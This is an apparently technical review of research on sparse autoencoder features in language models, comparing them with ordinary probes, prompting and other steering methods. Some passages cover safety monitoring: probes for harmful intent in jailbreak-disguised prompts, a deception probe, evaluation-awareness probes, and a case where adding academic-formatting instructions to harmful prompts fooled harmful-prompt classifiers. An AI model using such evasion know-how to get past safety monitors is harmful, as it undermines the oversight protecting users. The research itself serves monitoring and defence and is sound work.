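A feature in layer 8 of the model had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary", but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for forms of "hair". Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

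The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often made the model write associated words, such as "lenses" for a "contact" feature. A feature can respond to the input and still have a low input score. For example, a feature that responds to French recipes in general might be most active on tokens that are not on its list.

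Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. On *AxBench*'s scale from 0 to 2, features with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement because *AxBench* had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs. But in Arad and colleagues' own run without filtering, the averages were already 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering improved the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also removes concepts whose features steer badly, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts.

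Late features can be hard to steer with, despite the high output scores in late layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that, in a model with 9 billion parameters, 46% of the features tested at layer 36 failed to respond sufficiently at any strength, compared with 2.7% at layer 20. A late feature may promote its own words directly but have few layers left through which to influence anything else.

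Choosing the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour is also an unreliable way to steer it, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods. Features with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that the SAE may have split a concept into several features, with only some of them ranked highest.

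### Steering grids

Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then check the name by steering with that feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) proposes testing a grid instead. The rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions that distort the activation by the same amount, and the columns are steering strengths.

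They tried this on a feature in Qwen3-1.7B they labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. They asked the model about its identity while adding multiples of the feature's decoder direction. Activations at this layer typically had a length of about 1,600.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
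| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1,000 | 0% |

If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should have preserved the disclaimers or made them more common. At +500, the model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection", and only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for varied wording. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, with 88.9% of answers passing the wording check at −200. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label, but the share using a collective "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%. Such clean changes of voice may be uncommon, since a search through 50 Qwen features found no others.

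The effect of a feature can also depend on other features. Suppressing the disclaimer feature in Qwen, or either of two related ones, left recipes intact. Suppressing all three produced some recipes with a normal layout but meaningless codes instead of content, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activation equally and none of 360 for other groups of three features. The model may normally compensate when one of the three is missing. If so, testing one feature at a time would make each look unimportant.

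### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the SAEs by how well a language model's descriptions of their features predicted when those features were active, and by how well the features steered the models on *AxBench*. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

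The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. For two SAEs chosen at random, the more interpretable one was therefore better for steering about 65% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from how steering is tested. A judge checks whether the steered text contains the concept in the feature's description, so a feature with a wrong description gets a low steering score even if its effect is strong and consistent.

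The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. The correlation was −0.22 at about 520 active features, although that could be due to chance. Jørgensen and Hansen, using their own labels, found that SAEs with many active features could also steer well, so high sparsity may not be necessary.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. The scores were 13–41% higher than when features were selected by Arad and colleagues' output score. The paper reports a larger figure, 52.52%, because it divides the difference by the score without any selection.

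When the steering score covered only the selected features, its correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The interpretability score still covered each SAE as a whole, so the result shows that an SAE's average interpretability doesn't predict how well its best features steer. It doesn't show whether, among those features, the ones with better descriptions steer better.

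### Accurate readings without corrections

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can use an accurate probe to fix a model's mistakes. They used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which doctors had labelled 144 as hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

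The researchers tried several ways to make the model flag the hazards it had missed. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass information through thousands of named medical concepts that people can edit.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
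| Qwen: SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The paper concludes that Qwen has nearly perfect internal knowledge of the hazards, but that current interpretability methods cannot reliably turn this knowledge into correct answers. Neither claim generalises easily.

The probe's accuracy may have little to do with medical knowledge. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that identified only each text's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.964 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so wording may explain much of its success. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier, or testing a probe only on the cases written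 by doctors, would help show whether it does.

The model also detected more hazards than the main figure of 45% suggests, because the researchers searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the detection rate to 73%, leaving 39 missed hazards instead of 79. About half of the answers counted as errors for steering to correct were therefore probably correct already. These misclassified answers also affected the steering vectors, which the researchers built by subtracting the average activation on missed hazards from the average on detected ones.

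The researchers also didn't steer with the direction that had detected hazards so well. Their vector at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 to the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases. It corrected more hazards as its strength increased to 10, the highest they tried, so a higher strength might have worked better. But they tested the vector on the same cases they had used to build it, and the table doesn't show whether steering caused false alarms on harmless cases.

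The SAE result is the least informative. The researchers trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, compared with the 500 million that Korznikov and colleagues used. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, and the experiment changed just 20 of them. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But changing random features had no effect either, so the edits may have been too small to matter.

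The study shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee that a plausible steering vector will correct a model's errors, but it is much weaker evidence that changing activations cannot correct them. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe without steering, to flag cases for a person to review.

Steering may be better at making a model express uncertainty than at making it answer correctly. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models factual questions and steered them towards "unknown". The share of wrong answers replaced by "I don't know" rose by 18–44 percentage points for answers the models rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2–5 points for answers they gave consistently. Steering rarely produced the correct answer, even on questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt.

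## Detecting known concepts: SAE features against ordinary probes

A developer who wants to detect a concept such as harmful intent can train a probe on a model's activations h or on the feature activations z that an SAE computes from them. The second kind, called an SAE probe, is usually a logistic regression. An SAE discards part of every activation, so an SAE probe starts with less information, but researchers hoped it would still do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data.

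### Why researchers expected SAE features to help

A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights, so it can easily mix the concept with something else, as in the earlier example of French recipes and English contracts. An SAE probe limited to a single feature could use one for French or one for recipes, but not both. If it used the one for French, it would also work on French contracts. A person could read the descriptions of the selected features and delete any unrelated to the concept. A probe on a few SAE features has few weights to learn, so it should also need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels.

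### A test on 113 datasets

To test this in practice, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These range from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. They used the activation at the last token of each text, mostly in Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main experiments in Llama-3.1-8B.

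Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the positive and negative examples. The competing methods used raw activations and included logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The researchers then asked how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option, a test they call the "quiver of arrows". The practitioner first picks the ordinary method with the highest AUROC on validation data, and the result is that method's AUROC on separate test data. The choice is then repeated with SAE probes included. Adding an option can lower the result. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87, the practitioner picks the SAE probe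 and the test AUROC falls by 0.02.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. The researchers had expected little benefit under such easy conditions, so they also tried four harder ones:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** positives made up anything from 5% to 95% of the examples.
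- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels were false.
- **Distribution shift:** in eight tasks, the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example because they were in another language.

When data were scarce or imbalanced, adding SAE probes did not improve performance on average, even though the selection procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets. In the other two conditions, validation results don't reliably predict test results, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both conditions.

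The procedure put SAE probes at a slight disadvantage. It included several of them, which gave them more chances to win in validation by luck, and it broke ties in their favour, which were common when examples were few. But the best ordinary probes also performed better when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods directly. The results in Llama were similar, though they didn't test distribution shift there. They also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs, and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones.

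### A feature that worked only in English

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. A feature that a language model had described as responding to living rooms and parlours did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was 0.64. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description was too broad because it left out the language.

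SAE probes might also fail under distribution shift because they include irrelevant features. To test this, the researchers took the eight leading features for each of three tasks and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a logical entailment task, but it didn't help to identify politicians among historical figures. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so the main problem seems to be that relevant features stop working on unfamiliar data. The descriptions were also unreliable. The feature that did slightly better than the others on the French texts was one that o1 had ranked last because its description was about laboratory equipment.

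### How pooling changes the comparison

Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. These classifiers matched or slightly beat ones using raw activations on synthetic prompts, but in Claude 3 Sonnet they did slightly worse on prompts written by people. They described the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

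Part of the advantage for SAE features came from how the researchers pooled the raw activations. They took the highest value of each entry separately across all tokens. This works for SAE features, because a feature's highest value shows whether its pattern occurred anywhere in the text. It works badly for raw activations, whose individual entries have no special meaning. Suppose a concept's direction is (1, −1) and two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The first token scores 3, so it clearly expresses the concept. But taking the highest value of each entry gives (3, 3), which scores 0, so the pooled activations no longer show the concept.

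Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much the choice of pooling matters by counting how often SAE probes beat the ordinary ones:

| SAE probes use | Ordinary probes use | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value of each feature | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of the above | Last token or attention pooling | 8.7% |

SAE probes looked far more useful when only they had access to the whole text. Most of this gain disappeared when the ordinary probes could use attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. The percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60.

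Pooling may not explain all of Anthropic's results. When Bricken and colleagues translated their synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, the feature-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This is the opposite of the "living room" result. One possible reason is that 90% of this SAE's training data was about biology, so it may have learned features for dangerous biology that work in any language. But better pooling might have closed the gap.

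### Harmful intent in disguised prompts

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on recognising harmful intent in prompts disguised in unfamiliar ways, a task on which they thought SAEs might have an advantage. Their training data combined harmful and harmless requests. They disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks and changed some alarming requests to ask for something innocent, such as a word count. The out-of-distribution test used prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent changes that weren't in the training data.

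An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. Probes using about 5 to 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, although generalisation was supposed to be their strength. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also lost up to 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts. Because the ordinary probe was already almost perfect, the experiment could show whether SAE probes matched it, but could hardly show them doing better.

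The researchers consider four explanations:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even inside the model. It may depend on the values of the people who labelled the data, although the success of the linear probe would then be surprising.
2. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
3. Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the SAE altogether.
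4. The SAE may represent misleading patterns just as well as real ones. A one-feature probe trained on French recipes and English contracts has no reason to prefer the French feature to the recipe feature.

They suspect a mixture of these. The loss from using the reconstruction supports the second and third explanations, and so does an experiment with artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known features, so each concept really is a single direction and the first explanation can't apply. The best SAE design still reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 at detecting these features, while logistic regression reached 0.974. (F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the positives and most of its alarms are correct.)

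Other studies have found useful information in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decodability is Not Causality* measured the margin of one deception probe, which indicates how clearly the probe separates the two classes. The SAE's reconstruction preserved 26% of the margin, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing the 50 most important features changed a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2% of its predictions on the original activation. In Anthropic's experiments, a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the features. The researchers suggest that shrinkage may explain this, because it leaves a remnant of every active feature in the error.

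*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe trained on some combinations of concepts can fail on new ones. In a toy example, the training data contained the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on the missing pair, but sparse coding succeeded. It searches for the best set of active features separately for each input instead of using a fixed encoder. Sparse coding has not yet shown the same advantage on a task like detecting harmful intent.

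### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They didn't think their probing results alone justified this. But other groups had found that SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at steering and at removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and the few clear successes mostly involved narrow tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks on which they beat simpler methods, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

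The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said it might return to the research if someone solved the main problems with SAEs. It recommended that future work study why SAEs fail at practical tasks instead of making small improvements in reconstruction. Google DeepMind did release the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 later the same year.

Most later evidence on detection also favors ordinary probes over SAE features. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets they had not seen in training. Classifiers trained on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for those trained on SAE features. SAE features also detected concepts less well than difference in means on *AxBench*.

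### Results in favour of SAE probes

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI obtained better results with a much larger SAE in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The SAE had about 512,000 features and had processed GPT-4o's activations on 136 billion tokens. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Probes that used each SAE feature's highest value across the text generally worked better than probes that used the raw activation at the last token. With little training data, the SAE probes did worse on film reviews, perhaps because the last token already summarises the reviewer's opinion.

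These SAE probes still generalised worse than raw last-token probes in two of four tests that changed the text's language or format. Tillman and Mossing also didn't test attention pooling on raw activations, which removed most of the SAE probes' advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. They found that the features' scores worked equally well before the SAE set most of them to zero. The benefit therefore seems to come from the SAE's choice of directions and from pooling along them, rather than from having only a few active features per token.

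A less compute-intensive change to ordinary probes worked about as well. The researchers added a question to the end of each text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activation at the last token. This "prompted probe" needed fewer examples than the SAE probe and generalised at least as well as a standard last-token probe in all four tests. However, the model must process the text again with the question added.

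Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report a favourable result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each feature's activations over a whole text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Across different amounts of training data, this gave F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 for detecting toxic text in several languages, compared with 0.80–0.85 for raw activations, but the raw-activation classifier again used only the last token. The SAE classifier's F1 fell by 15–20% when it was trained on English and tested on other languages. Probes using 10 to 50 selected features had a higher average score across all the language tests, although their best scores were lower.

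Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar yes-or-no version of their pooled features and found it made the probes worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, points out that both groups tested pooling, so pooling alone can't explain why they disagree. The two studies also differed in their datasets, their baselines and how they selected features.

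The partly random SAEs described earlier also make good probes. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed five features per concept, SAEs with frozen encoder or decoder directions performed within 3–8% of fully trained ones.

The strongest evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial application. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to a Japanese company's AI agent. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers trained their probes on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones. The SAE probes, which Rakuten put into use, found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes that the researchers had tuned extensively. Every probe had to classify each token separately, so the SAE probes' advantage could not have come from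 seeing more of the text.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, was surprised by the result and offers several possible reasons. Real messages may have differed from the training data more than in earlier studies. The SAE was also relatively narrow, with only eight times as many features as the activation has entries, which may have reduced feature splitting. And many messages were in Japanese, which the underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, handles less well. On English data alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes at finding each item's exact boundaries, and better when a partial match was enough.

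SAE probes can beat well-designed ordinary probes, but clear cases are rare. For a concept with labelled examples, a probe on raw activations is the better starting point, with attention pooling if the evidence may be anywhere in the text. An SAE probe is worth adding when a suitable SAE already exists and the training data differ greatly from the data the detector will be used on.

### Finding mistakes in the training data

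SAE features were more consistently useful for showing what was wrong with a dataset. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one that responded to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the SAE. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

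Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Another feature scored about 0.99 on three sets of news articles, apparently because it detected how long the texts were.

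An SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. That may overstate the number of mistakes, since people disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

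On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression did. This is partly due to how the researchers selected the sentences, because a classifier that has learned the dataset's mistakes will get exactly these cases wrong. Across all the sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Simpler methods could find the same problems. Logistic regression trained on CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences, including the one about tobacco. When the researchers ran the classifier for ChatGPT's writing over millions of tokens of ordinary text, most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks. But they tried these methods only after the SAE had revealed the problems. An ordinary probe also combines everything it has learned into one score, so its highest-scoring texts may show only the strongest pattern, while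 an SAE can separate several.

Anthropic's researchers fooled their own classifiers using a feature that responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless training prompts. Adding such instructions to 300 harmful prompts made both the feature-based and the raw-activation classifiers rate almost all of those prompts harmless. Phrases chosen by looking at the most heavily weighted entries of the raw activations had much less effect, but this was a weak comparison because individual entries mean little. It would have been fairer to run the whole raw-activation classifier over ordinary text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

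The same approach can reveal problems in research on whether models recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined a probe that distinguished test prompts from ordinary use in Gemma-3-1B. Most of the features that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting, such as question-and-answer layout. No feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's, so looking for the feature closest to the probe would not have explained what the probe had learned.

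Anyone using SAE features in this way has to read the texts that activate them, because the automatic descriptions can be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the feature that best identified places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but it was automatically described as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone relying on that description would have concluded that the dataset was faulty.

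## Controlling known concepts: SAE features against other steering methods and prompting

A developer who wants a model to bring up or avoid a subject can say so in the prompt, fine-tune the model on examples, or steer with a vector computed from labelled texts. SAEs may let the developer steer without collecting any examples. Public collections contain tens of thousands of features with descriptions, so a developer could look up "coffee" and use the feature with that label for steering.

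### A common test for steering methods

*AxBench* compares these options on the same concepts, which come from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE features. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two chat models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts range from concrete ones, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", to vague ones, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

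Methods that need training got 144 examples per concept. Half were answers that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the Gemma model. The detection test used about 72 further examples per concept. Some were deliberately hard because they contained a related word in a different sense, as when a text about a river bank could test a detector for banking.

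For the steering test, the researchers took ten user requests per concept from a standard collection and had the model answer each one at 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the requests and measured the result on the other five. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for relevance to the request (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

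score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, asked a model how to say "good evening" in French while steering it towards alcohol. It correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. This response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When they asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while steering towards China, the model described Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but none for relevance, so it scored zero overall.

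### What worked best

The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, while LoReFT learns an edit to the activations that depends on their values. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote instructions telling Gemma to include the concept in its answers. The detection score in that row comes from asking GPT-4o-mini whether a text contains the concept.

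| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.912 | 0.026 |

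Prompting did best, and its lead grew with model size. It scored about 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B. ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark, scored 0.63 at the earlier layer in both models and less at the later one.

SAE features did badly even though the test concepts came from the features' own labels, so the SAE had a feature for every concept. For a concept that a developer chooses, the SAE may not have one. The SAE features were not far behind difference in means, which did better on 59% of the concepts, counting ties as half, but prompting did better than the SAE features on 94.5%.

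Poor labels explain much of the SAE's weakness at detection. Using the training examples instead of the labels to find the feature that best detected each concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Selecting features this way did not improve steering, which fits the earlier finding that features responding to a concept are often not the ones that produce it.

The detection scores may overstate how well the trained methods detect concepts. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 without using the model's activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a trained detector could rely partly on differences in style. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits this problem.

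The steering scores may understate how well some vectors can steer. To save computation, the researchers chose the training settings for each kind of vector by how well it detected concepts, not how well it steered. This may help explain why a vector optimised by gradient descent to produce the concept came last.

### Training one vector to detect and steer

ReFT-r1 trains a single vector w to do both jobs. For each text, the method first scores every token:

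sⱼ = max(0, w·hⱼ)

It then averages the k highest scores and adds that multiple of w to the activation at every token:

hⱼ′ = hⱼ + (average of the k highest scores) × w

Training adjusts w to minimise

L = −log P(y | x, with this edit) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

where x is the request and y is the desired answer. Suppose four tokens score 5, 3, 1 and 0, and k is 2. The edit adds 4w to every activation, and the penalty is λ × 1. A vector that doesn't respond to the text has an average score of zero, so it can't change the answer. A vector that responds strongly but pushes the model towards the wrong words makes y less likely. To get a low loss, w has to respond to the concept and also help to produce it. The penalty discourages it from responding to everything else.

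ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as difference in means did and steered more than twice as well. The training data for one concept cost less than a cent. *AxBench* trained vectors for about 16,000 concepts to replace an SAE's features, then fine-tuned a language model to predict a vector from a written description alone. On descriptions the model had not seen, its vectors detected concepts almost as well as the originals, but their steering score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.466 instead of 0.630. Unlike an SAE, ReFT-r1 can't find a concept that nobody has named.

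Several of the same researchers later improved the training in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They used pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. They trained the vector so that adding it made the answer with the concept more likely than the one without, and removing its direction from the activations did the opposite. Earlier training of this kind had kept the steered model close to the original. They dropped that restriction because the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They also varied the steering strength at random, which made training more stable.

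In Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the new training objective worked better than the older ones and considerably narrowed the gap with prompting, but did not close it. But when used to suppress a concept, the new vectors kept working under jailbreaks that defeated a prompt with the same aim.

### Better labels for SAE features

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in reply to *AxBench* that it had tested SAE features under the wrong labels. They used the Stack Exchange tags described earlier to relabel features at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts, discarded features that did little to promote their own words when amplified, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches from each of 11 forums.

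On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still did better. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features, using the features' Neuronpedia labels, and got scores much like the original ones. The improvement therefore seems to come from the features and labels they used, not from a better way of applying them.

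The comparison with LoRA is weak because LoRA's score comes from the old concepts, the Neuronpedia labels, and LoRA was never trained on the new tags. A tag such as "baseball" is a much simpler target than a label such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the labels, so LoRA might well have improved too. The only fair comparison in the study is between features and prompting on the same tags, where prompting scored higher.

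The SAE does better in that comparison when only the rating for including the concept counts. On this rating, the features came close to prompting, whereas features with Neuronpedia labels had been far behind. Jørgensen and Hansen take this as evidence that their labels are correct, not just easier for the judge to understand. If so, most of the remaining gap in the overall score comes from steered answers that are less fluent or less relevant.

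Part of the gain came from choosing good features, since the selected features steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia descriptions. The study therefore shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well towards popular topics, but not that a developer with a particular topic in mind will find a feature that steers well towards it. The method also worked at layer 17, which the researchers had left out when tuning it, but they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another public collection of SAEs.

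Arad and colleagues had also improved SAE steering by selecting features, in their case by output score. The selected features beat ReFT-r1's score in *AxBench* at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, but not at layer 20. However, even unselected features scored higher in their run than in the original *AxBench* run. At layer 31 this difference was 0.25, while SAE features and difference in means were only 0.02 apart in the original run. Arad and colleagues reran only the SAE, so it is unclear whether SAE features or difference in means would score higher if one team tuned both with equal care.

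Steering with more features does not reliably make up for choosing poor ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports tests with the 100 to 1,500 highest-ranked features on three tasks. Success rose quickly at first, but no method kept improving as features were added, and the larger sets eventually included features that had no effect or the wrong effect.

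### Two accounts of how *AxBench* chose the strength

Jørgensen and Hansen write that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, and they present their own choice of a separate strength for each feature as an improvement. But *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each method and concept, then multiplying it by the feature's largest activation. It also plots the distribution of the best strengths for each method, which only makes sense if the strengths varied. Separate strengths therefore can't explain why Jørgensen and Hansen's scores are higher.

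A smaller difference between the studies is how they chose the steering strength. *AxBench* chose among 14 strengths using answers to five requests. Jørgensen and Hansen generated answers to 20 requests at each of 20 strengths, and repeatedly used about three-quarters of them to choose the strength and the rest to test it. A choice based on five answers is more likely to miss the best strength, which lowers the test score of any method that works only in a narrow range. Prompting has no strength to choose, so it was unaffected. But the effect is probably modest, since random features scored about the same in both studies.

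Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the features, but that doesn't explain the improvement either. In *AxBench*, clamping did worse than addition in both models, with an average score of 0.088 compared with 0.165.

### Comparing methods at equal strength

In 2024, shortly before *AxBench*, Bhalla and colleagues compared methods that changed the activations by the same amount, instead of giving each method its best strength. They treated every interpretability method as an encoder, which turns an activation into named features, and a decoder, which turns the edited features back into an activation. An SAE already has both parts. They also included the logit lens, which multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. Each word then counts as a feature, and an approximate inverse of the matrix serves as the decoder. The tuned lens works the same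 way after a learned linear adjustment.

They steered four models towards ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and measured the size of each edit as

‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

For edits of the same size, the two lenses usually succeeded more often than SAE features, probes or difference-in-means vectors. The probes steered poorly even though each had detected its topic with 100% accuracy. The researchers think probes and difference-in-means vectors did poorly because they picked up misleading patterns in the data, and SAE features did poorly because their labels were inaccurate. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee responded to beans. Prompting produced more coherent text than any of these methods at a similar success rate.

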